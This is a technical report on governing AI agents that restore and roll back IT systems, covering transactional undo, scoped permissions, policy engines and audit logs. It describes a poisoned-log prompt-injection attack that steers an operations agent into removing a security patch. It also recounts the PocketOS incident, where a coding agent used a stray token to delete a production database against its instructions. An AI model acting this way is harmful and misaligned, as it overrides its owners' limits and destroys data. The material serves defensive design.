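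In one example, the agent moves work off a faulty machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, so the change stays. In another, the agent installs a faulty version of a program. Severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. Since every transaction ends no worse than it began, a long series of them can't end worse than the original fault, though customers may still notice the temporary rises in severity.

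Before each change, STRATUS saves the old state of the item it is about to alter on a stack. To undo the transaction, it restores these states one at a time, starting with the latest. This reverts only what the agent changed, unlike restoring a full snapshot. No language model decides what to restore, so a model's error about the system's state can't distort the undo the way one did in the Gemini CLI incident.

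The guarantee requires that only one agent change the system at a time, that each transaction be short, and that the undo restore the earlier state exactly. To make exact undo possible, STRATUS blocks actions it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that perfect undo remains difficult for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. The lock also covers only STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer could still change something halfway through a transaction.

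Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with the language model GPT-4o on two sets of simulated cloud faults. The table shows how many faults STRATUS repaired with and without its main features.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 9 |
| Retries from wherever the last attempt ended, without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

Undoing failed repairs made a large difference on AIOpsLab, because the agent could start each attempt from the original fault instead of from the damage left by the last attempt. It made no difference on ITBench, where the agent resolved eight problems by restarting the affected programs, because the injected fault did not survive a restart. Chen and colleagues note that restarting would often fail with real faults.

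With so few problems, the size of the benefit is uncertain, and newer models may need fewer attempts. The tests also ran on emulated systems, which is common in this field. In *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, Balasubramanian (2026) sorted 1,003 studies of cloud and edge computing by their strongest evidence and found that only 15.8% used production data or a production deployment.

STRATUS is still the best argument for letting an agent undo its own changes without human approval, because it records the old values itself, keeps each group of changes small, and reverses changes soon after making them. It is a much weaker argument for letting an agent restore a snapshot without approval when that would reverse other people's work.

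The severity score is also flawed because it counts alerts, service problems and unhealthy machines but not permissions. If an agent repaired a fault by restoring an old access list, the alerts would clear, severity would fall, and STRATUS would keep the restored list, including any leaked key on it.

### Why a reversible restore still needs permission

The retailer could make the gateway restore almost fully reversible by copying the current disk first. If the restore was a mistake, an engineer could put the copy back, along with the patch, the payment records and the revocation. By the usual rule, the restore would then seem suitable to run automatically.

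Suppose the agent restores the 02:00 snapshot at 14:05, and an engineer notices the problem and puts the 14:00 copy back at 14:35. For half an hour, the leaked key works on a gateway without the patch. An attacker could then copy customers' card details or issue refunds to their own accounts. Restoring the 14:00 copy would not undo the theft of the card details. The retailer would also have to recover the payments made during that half hour, because they are missing from the 14:00 copy.

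A better score could account for this. For each action, the retailer could estimate how long a mistake would last, how much harm it would do per minute, and what harm would remain after the action was undone. The gateway restore would then score badly because of the revived key. However, the score would still measure only possible damage.

Neither r nor B indicates whether an action is permitted, because neither accounts for who owns the target, who made the change that the agent wants to reverse, or what the agent's authority covers. An agent that gave itself administrator rights for ten minutes and then removed them would have made a small, reversible change that nobody had allowed. An agent can also have permission for an irreversible action, such as when the owner of a test server asks it to erase the server.

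The retailer should therefore check authority first. If no approval or standing authorization covers the proposed action on that target, the agent may not run it, whatever its score. Managers can use reversibility and blast radius to decide which standing authorizations to grant. When the agent acts, these factors can also be a reason to send an unusually risky case to a person, even if a standing authorization covers it.

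### Recovery triggered by a false alert

So far the alert has been genuine, but an attacker may be able to write part of what the agent reads, because monitoring data often contains text from outside. For example, when a customer sends a malformed payment request, the gateway may copy part of it into an error log. An attacker can send such a request on purpose and choose its wording.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, presents an automated attack on IT operations agents that works this way and requires no prior knowledge of the target. Schneier (2025) notes in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* that the harmful repairs it can cause include downgrading a program to a vulnerable version. Most scoring rules would treat this rollback as reversible.

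At the retailer, an attacker might send hundreds of failing payment requests and use their text to blame the morning's patch and recommend the previous version. The agent would see a real rise in errors and what looks like a known remedy. If it removed the patch, it would reopen the weakness the attacker wanted to exploit. The errors would stop as soon as the attacker stopped sending requests, so the repair would appear to have worked.

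One defence is to clean the data before the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues propose a filter that relies on the fixed structure of monitoring data, in which text from users plays only a small part. In their experiments, the filter reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model as the filter. They hid 200 hostile texts in realistic log entries. The model recognized 25% of them without the filter and 94.5% with it. The filtered version wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The median response time rose from 0.3 to 14 seconds, which is acceptable before a restore but too slow for checking every login.

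Such a filter looks for instructions, though, and lets through entries that only describe an event, so a false entry about a file change would probably pass. The hostile texts also came mostly from general collections of harmful requests, not from attempts to trigger a particular repair.

Koutidis and colleagues therefore also limit what the agent can do if it is misled. It can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and ordinary software checks the details and builds the command. In a live test with three staged attacks, the agent proposed 41 actions, all of which waited for approval. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once it proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, in a format the software would have rejected.

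In the other four cases, the attacker was using a stolen account, and the agent proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled the account. Koutidis and colleagues count this as contained because blocking an address is on the list, but the attacker could have returned with the same account from another address. A short list limits the harm an agent can do, but the agent can still choose the wrong action from it. A format check can't detect a wrong address that is correctly formatted.

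Their list leaves out configuration rollback, which they would allow only with a longer list or a person's approval. GuardedAct always runs it automatically. They differ because the systems have different purposes. Rollback is often the right remedy when a recent change caused a fault, but when an attacker may have written the evidence, rollback may undo the change that is keeping the attacker out.

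### Limiting the harm from a wrong diagnosis

Before restoring anything, the agent should confirm the problem from a source the attacker can't write to. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, recommends comparing different kinds of signals and taking independent measurements. At the retailer, the backup system could compare the flagged file with a clean copy. Two alerts based on the same gateway log would not be independent, because one false entry could cause both.

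The agent should also confirm that the evidence justifies the specific remedy. If an attacker tampers with a file, any check for changes to that file will confirm the tampering. That evidence justifies replacing the file, but not restoring the whole disk. Independent checks take time, so the agent may need to isolate the gateway while it waits for the results.

Rate limits reduce the damage when confirmation fails. Koutidis and colleagues cap the number of actions in each round and enforce a waiting period before the same rule can act on the same target again. Suppose the retailer has 200 servers and allows two automatic restores an hour. An attacker who planted false alerts about all 200 servers could cause only two wrong restores in the first hour. But recovering from a real attack on all 200 would take 100 hours at that rate, so the incident lead needs a way to raise the limit. The retailer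 should also apply the waiting period to all actions on a server, whichever rule triggers them, or an attacker could avoid it by setting off a different rule.

Staged execution applies a repair to a small part of the business before the rest. The agent could restore the gateway on an isolated network, send it 5% of payments for ten minutes, and move the remainder only if those succeed. At 100 payments a minute, a faulty restore would affect about 50 payments in that time instead of 1,000. Staging catches problems that appear quickly, such as failed payments. An attacker may wait longer than ten minutes to use a key that the restore reactivated, so the retailer still has to compare the keys before the first stage.

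Finally, the agent needs a limit on how many times it may attempt a repair. A failed repair suggests that the diagnosis was wrong, and another attempt based on the same diagnosis may do more harm. But one attempt is sometimes too few. STRATUS solved only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with its first plan, and it may retry up to nine times. That is reasonable on a test system where each attempt is small and fully undone. Fully restoring a payment gateway nine times would be reckless, because each attempt risks losing data and restoring access that had been revoked. The retailer might allow three attempts at restarting a test server but only one at restoring the gateway, and it should store the count where restoring the agent can't reset it.

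What the agent does after its last attempt matters as much as the limit on attempts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud engineering system in which every test run ended in either a verified deployment or a recorded failure after a limited number of attempts. An attacker may want the agent to fail, and could sabotage the only permitted restore or, as the survey of network and IT agents warns, plant documents that make an agent refuse to act at all. Therefore, when the retailer's agent stops, it should leave the gateway isolated, keep payments running through the spare, and send the incident lead a list of what it tried.

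## Limiting the authority and checking it when the action runs

Software can enforce only the limits that a permission spells out. A one-sentence permission such as "The agent may restore the gateway" would allow the security agent to replace one file, overwrite the whole disk, use last month's snapshot, or repeat any of these actions tomorrow.

### What a recovery permission should specify

The retailer already lets its agent replace a tampered file under a standing authorization. When the agent asks to do so at 14:05, the policy engine could issue a permission with eight fields.

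| Field | Value for the gateway |
|---|---|
| Actor | The security agent's own account |
| Action | Replace one file with an earlier copy |
| Target | The tampered file on the production gateway |
| Permitted restore point | That file's copy in the 02:00 snapshot, by identifier |
| Conditions | Save the tampered file first; keep the current access list and patch level |
| Number of uses | One |
| Expiry | 14:35, after 30 minutes |
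| Who can revoke it | The incident lead, the payments manager or their deputies |

Unlike an ordinary change, a restore needs a source as well as a target. If the permission didn't specify the source, the agent could restore the file from a month-old snapshot that contains an older weakness. The conditions also prevent the agent from undoing part of the morning's patch. If the patch changed this file, the 02:00 copy is the unpatched version, so the agent would have to stop, and an engineer could take a clean copy from the patch itself.

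Thirty minutes is plenty of time to copy a file, and the evidence behind the request is unlikely to go out of date in that time. The retailer has to count uses of the permission on a separate server, because a restore could otherwise reset the count and make a used-up permission usable again.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds permissions from similar parts: a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and an expiry time. Every permission must expire, and an actor that passes one on may shorten its duration but not extend it. Long-running work depends on renewals, each of which leaves a record.

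The same design also covers agents that hand work to other software. The last actor in the chain can use only the permissions that every actor in the chain holds. Suppose the incident lead may restore anything on the gateway, the agent may replace files on the gateway and on test servers, and the backup tool may write to any disk. When the lead asks the agent and the agent calls the tool, the tool may only replace files on the gateway.

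This rule is weak when somebody withdraws a permission early. Tallam records the permissions each actor held at the moment of delegation, and the published algorithm removes expired permissions but has no step for withdrawn ones. If the incident lead loses her role at 14:10, the agent could keep the authority she delegated until it expires at 14:35. The retailer therefore needs to look up revocations separately, and the expiry time limits the damage if that lookup fails.

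### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. An AI coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The founder, Crane, posted his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, the coding tool Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups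 attached to the volume.

The token had almost none of the eight limits. Anyone with a copy could use it repeatedly, for actions unrelated to domains, on production as well as test systems. The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane argues that such instructions only advise a model, and that enforcement belongs in the provider's interface and token system. The incident supports him, since the provider's interface carried out the deletion despite the instructions.

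When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars that the restored database had no record of, and he was rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing some newer clients who were missing from the database, because its records were outside the recovery boundary.

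The provider's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that Railway later recovered the database and that the customer has all its data again. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the founder confirmed the recovery. The incident caused serious disruption but, by both accounts, no permanent loss of the database.

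Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but the token in this incident had access to the whole account, and the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment should have prevented the deletion. However, the only finer permissions Abdelwahab describes are for outside apps that act for a user, so Crane may still be right that a token could not be limited to one kind of operation.

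They also describe the backups differently. Crane believed that the only recent ones had been on the deleted volume. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have set up no backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Other customers had reason to expect permanent loss. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum about a volume deleted about eleven days earlier, a Railway employee called deletion through the programming interface immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the dashboard.

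Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and it may not cover data that an agent deletes from inside a database. In another forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had accidentally deleted a schema and its contents asked for the same kind of recovery, and someone replied that it was a very different case.

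### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

An agent that restores backups should have no authority to delete them. Restoring requires permission only to read the backup and write to the target. If the restore goes wrong, that backup may be the only way to try again. An attacker who takes over the agent would also want to delete the backups first, because the victim could then recover only with the attacker's help, if at all.

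The retailer should give its agent read-only access to backups and store them under an account that the agent can't administer. Removing the delete command from the agent's permissions isn't enough, because the agent might still overwrite a backup, shorten its retention period, or delete the key that decrypts it. Backups can also be lost when an agent deletes something else. The PocketOS agent asked to delete a volume, and the backups were deleted with it.

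Restoring a backup can delete other backups. On Railway, it removes any newer ones, according to its documentation. If the retailer's system did the same, restoring the 02:00 snapshot could delete a copy that the agent had made at 14:00 as a precaution. Railway reduces this risk by keeping the old volume and waiting for the user to review the change before applying it. A system without these protections should store the precautionary copy somewhere that the restore can't affect.

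Old backups still have to be deleted so that storage doesn't fill up. A separate job with its own account can do this on a fixed schedule, with a delay before each deletion becomes final. If the agent runs out of space during an incident, it can ask two administrators to approve an early deletion. They may take a while to answer, but buying more storage for a day in the meantime is usually cheaper than losing the last clean copy.

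### One path for changes and rollbacks

Railway had protected deletions in its dashboard but left another route open. The retailer could make a similar mistake by requiring approval for new changes while letting its backup tool accept restores directly. Changes and restores should both pass through the same enforcement point, a component outside the agent that every action must go through and that can refuse it.

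The table shows the path's seven steps for a new patch and for the repair of the tampered file, assuming that the retailer requires an engineer to approve the patch.

| Step | Installing a new patch | Replacing the tampered file |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent names the patch and the server | The agent names the file and the copy to restore |
| Policy check | A rule allows it with approval | The standing authorization allows it |
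| Approval, if needed | The engineer on duty agrees | Not needed |
| Recheck | The server and the permission are as they were at approval | The file and the permission are as they were at the request |
| Execution | A credential that can install only this patch | A credential that can write only this file |
| Verification | The new version runs and payments succeed | The file matches the clean copy and the revoked key still fails |
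| Receipt | A record of the change | A record of the change |

The policy check should judge an action by its effects rather than by the name of the command. Tallam warns that an agent can avoid a rule about one command by achieving the same effect with another. For instance, a rule might require approval before the agent runs the command that grants administrator rights. The agent could still add an administrator without approval by restoring an old access list that contains an extra one. A rule that covers every action resulting in new administrator rights would catch both.

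To run the approved action, the enforcement point obtains a credential that works only for that action and expires after a few minutes. The enforcement point should use the credential directly and never pass it to the agent, so that no copy remains in a file for another agent to find. Railway's newer connection for AI tools partly follows this approach. Abdelwahab says it uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the tool can reach.

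A short lifetime offers little protection if the credential is too broad. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a token that expired after five minutes would still have allowed it. A very short lifetime can also disrupt a large restore, because if the credential expires halfway through, the disk may contain a mixture of old and new data. The enforcement point should estimate how long the restore will take before starting it and make the credential last that long, or restore to a spare disk and switch over only when the copy is complete.

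The agent shouldn't verify its own work, for the same reason it shouldn't approve its own proposal. Ordinary software can compare the restored file with the clean copy and check that the revoked key no longer works. Putting the saved file back after a failed check is another recovery action, and the original permission should specify whether the agent may take it.

### Why the last check comes just before execution

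An approval is based on what the approvers knew about the system when they gave it. Suppose that at 14:10 the payments manager and the incident lead approve a full restore of the 02:00 snapshot on an isolated network. They know about the leaked key, so their approval requires software to revoke that key again before the gateway goes back into service. At 14:30 the administrator discovers that a second key has leaked and revokes it. The restore starts at 14:40. If it follows the approved plan exactly, it will make the second key valid again, because the plan revokes only the first.

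Nobody in this example made a mistake at approval. A recheck at 14:40 would compare the current list of revoked keys with the list the approvers saw, find the new entry and stop the restore. The incident lead could then take a minute to add the second key to the plan, instead of discovering later that an attacker had used it.

There can still be a short gap between the recheck and the restore. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) closes a similar gap by giving the record of permissions a version number that rises with every change. When an agent reserves authority for a replacement version of itself, the reservation includes the current number. The system checks the number and carries out the replacement as one indivisible operation, so no other change can happen between the two steps. If the number has risen, the reservation is no longer valid.

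The retailer could apply this to the gateway, but it would have to choose carefully what the number covers. The gateway constantly writes new payment records, and if each one raised the number, every approval would be out of date within seconds. The recheck should cover only the facts the decision depended on. For the single file, those are the file's contents, the access list, the patch level and the permission itself. For the full restore, they also include how much payment data would be lost. That amount grows with every minute of delay, so the managers could approve a maximum, such as all payments up to 14:45.

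Some changes should not stop the action. If an unrelated alert closes while the approvers are deciding, restarting the approval would only prolong the outage. A recheck that fails too often would also add to approval fatigue.

### Rollback as one of six decisions

Tallam's architecture has five parts, called planes. The reasoning plane is a policy engine that makes each decision once, based on the agent's plan, what the agent has done so far and who gave it its authority. The other four planes, which most companies already have, enforce the decision: the network, the identity system, the endpoints (the machines on which software runs) and the data systems. The engine can step in at seven points, from the agent's first plan to the sealing of the record. The fifth, just before an action takes effect, is the last at which the engine can stop the action without having to undo anything.

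Most policy engines can only allow or refuse. This one can let an action proceed or choose among six other decisions.

| Decision | What happens | Example at the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits until a condition is met | Wait while the engine checks the permission again |
| Escalate | A person or a higher authority decides | Send a full restore to the two managers |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | Allow file replacement but no other writes |
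| Modify | The engine changes the request | Replace "latest snapshot" with an identifier |
| Defer | The action waits for a condition, with a deadline | Wait for the spare to pass a health check |
| Rollback | The agent returns to a checkpoint and the system undoes or offsets its actions | Remove an address block that stopped real payments |

Treating rollback as a policy engine decision is useful because the engine checks and records it like any other decision. However, three of the design's rules would let rollbacks run with less scrutiny than they need.

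A rule that authorizes an action under some condition also authorizes reversing the action if the condition stops being true. This suits the case where the agent blocked an address and removed the block after three minutes, but Tallam sets no general time limit. The original permission should include a time limit on the right to undo, and the undo should go through the same recheck as any other action.

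Second, a rollback restores the permissions that the agent had at the checkpoint. If the engine narrowed them after the checkpoint because the agent had read confidential data, restoring them may be harmless, provided the rollback also erases the data from the agent's memory. But if the engine narrowed them because the agent was behaving suspiciously, the rollback would return authority to an agent that may be compromised. Expired permissions do not return, because the engine removes them before each decision. It should also remove permissions that it had revoked for suspicious behavior.

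Third, the engine starts a rollback if one of the planes that must confirm an action can't carry out its part. A failure in the identity system could then set off a recovery action while the system is already in trouble.

Tallam built the core of the policy engine and tested it with simulated agents and planes. In 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, it always calculated the correct permissions and rejected every attempt to expand them. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average, so the policy check itself would add almost no time to a restore. None of the reported tests involved a rollback. Many existing agent systems also don't let the engine step in before the agent calls a tool, so it could stop an action only at the last opportunity.

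### When a missed deadline starts a rollback

If the condition for a deferred action isn't met by its deadline, the engine evaluates the situation again and, according to Tallam, often pauses the agent or asks a person. But the design also allows a deferred decision to "time out into Rollback", so a recovery action that nobody requested can start because no signal arrived from a machine or a person.

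Automatic rollback is sometimes the right response to a missing health check result. Suppose the agent moves 5% of payments to the spare and waits two minutes for a health check before moving the rest. If no result arrives, returning the 5% to the gateway is safer than leaving customers on a spare that may not work. The change is small, the agent made it itself, and the person who approved the move could have approved the return at the same time.

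In another case, the agent blocks an attacker's addresses and waits for the monitoring system to confirm that the attack has stopped before it takes the next step. The attacker disables the monitoring system, so no confirmation arrives by the deadline. The engine then rolls back the unfinished work, which removes the block. The attacker can do this just by preventing a message from arriving, without forging an approval or misleading the agent.

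Zhu and Wang's design is stricter. A timeout never counts as permission when information is missing, and any fallback needs its own authority. The retailer could combine the two approaches by allowing a timeout to start a rollback only if the original permission names that rollback, it reverses only the agent's own changes, and it removes no protection against an attacker. Otherwise, the agent should leave things as they are and alert the incident lead. A half-finished repair may then keep the gateway offline for longer, but the spare can carry payments in the meantime.

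### Fresh authority for a restored agent

The retailer may also have to roll back the security agent, for example because a new version makes poor decisions. The old version's files may include a record of the permissions and budget it had when the retailer last used it. If the restored agent relied on that record, the retailer would lose track of everything spent since then.

Zhu and Wang study agents that can rewrite their own code, copy themselves and return to earlier versions. They treat each activated version as a new generation with its own number and authority, even if its code is identical to another generation's. A restored version therefore counts as a successor to the version it replaces. It needs fresh evidence that it is fit to run, from someone the proposer of the change doesn't control, and it can't reuse approvals that the old version held.

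The budget rule is a simple inequality:

spent so far + remaining budgets of all active versions ≤ original grant

Suppose the retailer gives its agent 100 units, each of which permits one automatic repair. The agent has used 60 when the retailer restores an earlier version, whose files show 90 units left. If the retailer accepted that figure, the agent could make 150 repairs in total. Under the rule, the restored version can receive at most 40 units, the number left from the original 100. If the retailer runs two copies of the agent, they have to share the 40 units, perhaps 25 for one and 15 for the other.

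A single transaction retires the current version of the agent and activates the restored one, so the two can never both spend the remaining units at the same time. The record of spending is outside the agent, so restoring the agent's files doesn't change it.

If the retailer revokes a version because an attacker has compromised it, every version descended from it also loses its authority at its next controlled action, even if it was offline when the revocation happened. An ordinary rollback is then impossible, because the restored version would inherit from the revoked one. The retailer would have to stop all active versions and issue a new grant from an independent source. The new grant has its own spending limit, and the 60 units already spent don't count against it. If the issuer granted another 100, total spending could reach 160, so the limit of 40 holds only under the original grant.

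The design covers versions of an agent's software. A crashed agent that resumes an earlier conversation with unchanged software is a slightly different case, but the retailer could reasonably apply the rule there too, because the old conversation may contain the same out-of-date budget.

### What the proof and the tests cover

Zhu and Wang prove that their design keeps these promises if ten assumptions hold.

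| Assumption | What it would require at the retailer |
|---|---|
| Complete control of actions | Every protected action passes through the enforcement point |
| Authentic records | The agent can't forge identities, approvals or evidence |
| Permanent history | Nobody can erase revocations, retirements or spending |
| Complete ancestry | Every later version has one registered parent |
| Accurate descriptions | The system keeps every detail of an action that a rule depends on |
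| Indivisible changes | A handover happens completely or not at all |
| Independent evidence | The agent doesn't control whoever vouches for it |
| No growth in authority | A successor gets no more than its predecessor had left |
| Complete revocation | The system checks for revocations at every action and handover |
| Safe repetition | Sending the same request twice has one effect and one charge |

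The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. At PocketOS, the agent found a working token in a forgotten file. If the retailer's agent found a token that let it bypass the enforcement point, the proof would not cover what happened next. Keeping a permanent history is also difficult, because the retailer might have to restore the spending record itself from a backup.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 prepared cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They ran each case through two ways of sending commands, and all 64 replays gave the expected answer. In a separate test, an agent had used 90 of 100 units, and its successor could use only the last 10. They also stopped the program at 16 points during a handover. It recovered to the state before the handover 12 times and to the state after it 4 times, and it never ended up with two active versions or none.

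These results show that the prototype follows its own rules in the situations its designers chose. The 64 tests aren't independent, because both ways of sending commands used the same cases and the same underlying record. The prototype also doesn't verify who is sending a command, and without that a real system's other checks would mean little. The crash test covered one method of saving files, so it can't show how a database spread over several data centres would behave.

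Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to two public systems for agents that change themselves, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, they started one changed descendant in a new process, gave it authority, and confirmed that the prototype refused its predecessor. They added the controls around the systems rather than building them in, and they didn't run the Darwin Gödel Machine's full evolutionary process. They also didn't deploy the prototype in production, so the study doesn't estimate how often a company's agents would get around the controls or how many legitimate recoveries the controls would delay.

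## What the record of a recovery action must contain

A restore can destroy the records needed to judge it later. Suppose the retailer runs the full restore that the payments manager and the incident lead approved at 14:10, and the gateway keeps its logs and approvals on its own disk. Restoring the 02:00 snapshot overwrites that disk, erasing the attacker's traces, the approval, and the log entry for the start of the restore. The log then has no entries between 02:00 and the restart, so a reader could mistake the restore for a power cut.

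The retailer can avoid this by capturing the evidence before restoring anything and by keeping the log where neither the agent nor the restore can alter it.

### Capturing evidence before the restore

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memories and skills, recommends isolating faulty state and recording where it came from before deleting it. Otherwise the repair erases the evidence investigators need to reconstruct the incident.

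At the gateway, this means disconnecting the server from the network but leaving it running. Switching it off would clear its memory, which may contain the attacker's program and details of its open connections. The backup system copies the memory before the disk because memory changes faster. It also calculates a hash of each copy, a short code that in practice changes if the data changes at all. The retailer can later use the hashes to show that nobody has altered the copies.

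In this example, payments move to the spare at 14:12 and the copying lasts until 14:38. Restoring the snapshot onto a new disk and setting the old one aside would be quicker, because only the memory would need copying. The retailer must label the old disk clearly, or somebody may restore from it and bring the tampered file back. Neither method recovers log entries that the attacker deleted before anyone noticed, so the gateway should also send each entry to another machine as soon as it writes it.

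### Keeping the log out of reach

The survey by Chen and colleagues also recommends keeping audit and recovery records where the agent has no authority to write. At the retailer, the enforcement point and the backup system would write the entries to a separate log server. The log should still include the agent's explanation, marked as the agent's own account.

A related NIST SP 800-53 control, AU-9, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires organizations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to send an alert when they detect any of these. Audit information includes log settings, which matter here because a restore can bring back old ones. If the retailer had moved its log server that morning, the restored gateway would send its entries to the old address instead of the new server.

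However, AU-9 covers only unauthorized changes, and the two managers authorized the restore. The retailer should therefore state in its rules that approval of a restore never includes permission to erase logs.

### The fields, and the gateway's record

According to Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, NIST requires an audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. An entry could meet all six requirements by stating that the backup system successfully restored the gateway at 14:43 at the security agent's request, yet omit which snapshot the system used, who agreed to it, and what the retailer lost. NIST's explanation, in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, mentions the system's security after the event as one possible outcome to record. Recording that would at least reveal a missing patch.

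*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes guidance to also record the person who authorized the action and the result of the policy check. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends that records of trial updates to an agent include hashes of the old and new versions, the reason for any rollback, and any compensating actions. None of these lists includes the legitimate changes that a rollback removes, so the retailer has to add them.

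The table contains the full record for the gateway, with the question that each field should help somebody answer later.

| Field | Later question | Entry for the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Number, target and time | Which action was this? | Recovery R-118; server GW-1, whole disk; 14:43 to 15:05 |
| Trigger and evidence | Was there a real problem? | Alert at 14:00 about a file that differs from its clean copy; copies of memory and disk finished at 14:38, with their hashes |
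| Actor and model version | Which other decisions may contain the same error? | Proposed by the security agent, version 3.2, using the model release of 1 September; carried out by the backup system |
| Authority relied on | Was the action allowed? | Approval A-52, for one use before 16:00, with no loss of payment records from after 14:45 |
| Approvers and what they saw | Did they know what they were accepting? | Payments manager and incident lead at 14:10; exact copy of the request, which listed one leaked key; second key added by the incident lead at 14:42 |
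| State before | What could the retailer put back? | The disk copy, the access list and the installed patch |
| Restore point | What did the server return to? | Snapshot S-0200, taken at 02:00, with its hash |
| Changes lost | What needs redoing? | The patch and two key revocations, all redone by 15:15; payment records and logs from 02:00 to 14:12, saved in the disk copy |
| External effects left in place | What could the restore not undo? | Payments the banks had processed, emails to customers, and anything the attacker had copied |
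| Result of verification | Did it work, and what is still open? | At 15:20 the file was clean, the server refused both keys, the patch was present and a test payment succeeded; three payments at the banks have no match in the disk copy |

The retailer should write these entries as the events happen. Someone filling in the record that evening would know about the second leaked key, and might wrongly write that the managers had known about it at 14:10. The failed recheck at 14:40 also needs its own entry, with the reason, because either a newly revoked key or a failure to reach the list of revoked keys would stop the restore.

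The actor field should identify the agent even when it uses somebody else's access. In the AWS incident, the agent Kiro had an engineer's permissions, so a log that recorded only the account could have made Kiro's actions look like the engineer's.

The evidence field should list everything the agent relied on, including its own stored notes. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that if a record contains only the final action, operators may retrain a model when the real problem is a bad entry in its memory. They also describe a study, *When Context Gets Root*, in which automatic reviewers identified an action as risky but approved it because the system had presented an attacker's text as the user's request. A copy of what the approver saw should therefore include the source of each item.

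FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* says another NIST control, AU-10, requires "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. FedRAMP's minimum list of those actions includes modifying, deleting and approving data, so AU-10 would cover both the restore and the managers' approval. The usual evidence is a digital signature, which shows that somebody used the manager's key but not that the manager read the request. The U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standards* (2025) lists AU-9 for systems at every impact level but AU-10 only for high-impact ones.

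NIST has not yet adapted these controls to agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project proposes separate versions for single agents and groups of agents, but by 20 October 2026 NIST had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The project was renamed after a September 2026 executive order changed the government's term for AI.

### Recording an action before and after it runs

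If the log recorded only finished actions and the power failed at 14:50, the log would not show the restore, even though the gateway's disk held a mixture of old and new data. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with write-ahead logging, a method from databases. Before an agent acts, the system writes an entry with a unique number, the time, the user's original task and the status "incomplete". A monitor checks that the action fits the task. Once the action succeeds, the system changes the status to "complete". After a crash, it repeats only the actions still marked "incomplete".

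However, an incomplete entry doesn't show whether the action failed or succeeded just before the crash. Repeating the restore is fairly safe while the gateway is isolated, because the same snapshot overwrites the same disk, but repeating a refund is not. AID-Guard, another system that Chen and colleagues describe in their survey, keeps the authorization reserved while the outcome is unknown. It allows another attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect and can no longer arrive late. The retailer could similarly add a third status, "unknown", to stop the agent from retrying until a person or an automated check had verified the result.

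SAFEFLOW also changes an existing entry when an action finishes. In a log that allows no edits, the retailer would instead add a second entry that refers to the first.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

A log that accepts new entries but no edits or deletions is append-only. An administrator may still be able to turn that restriction off, so many designs also link the entries with hashes. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, the hash of each entry depends on the one before it:

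hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n − 1, n, content of entry n)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data of any length into a 64-character code, called a hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:10, managers approve restoring S-0200 to GW-1 | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 14:43, restore of S-0200 to GW-1 starts | a41f | 7c09 |
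| 3 | 15:20, checks pass | 7c09 | e2d8 |

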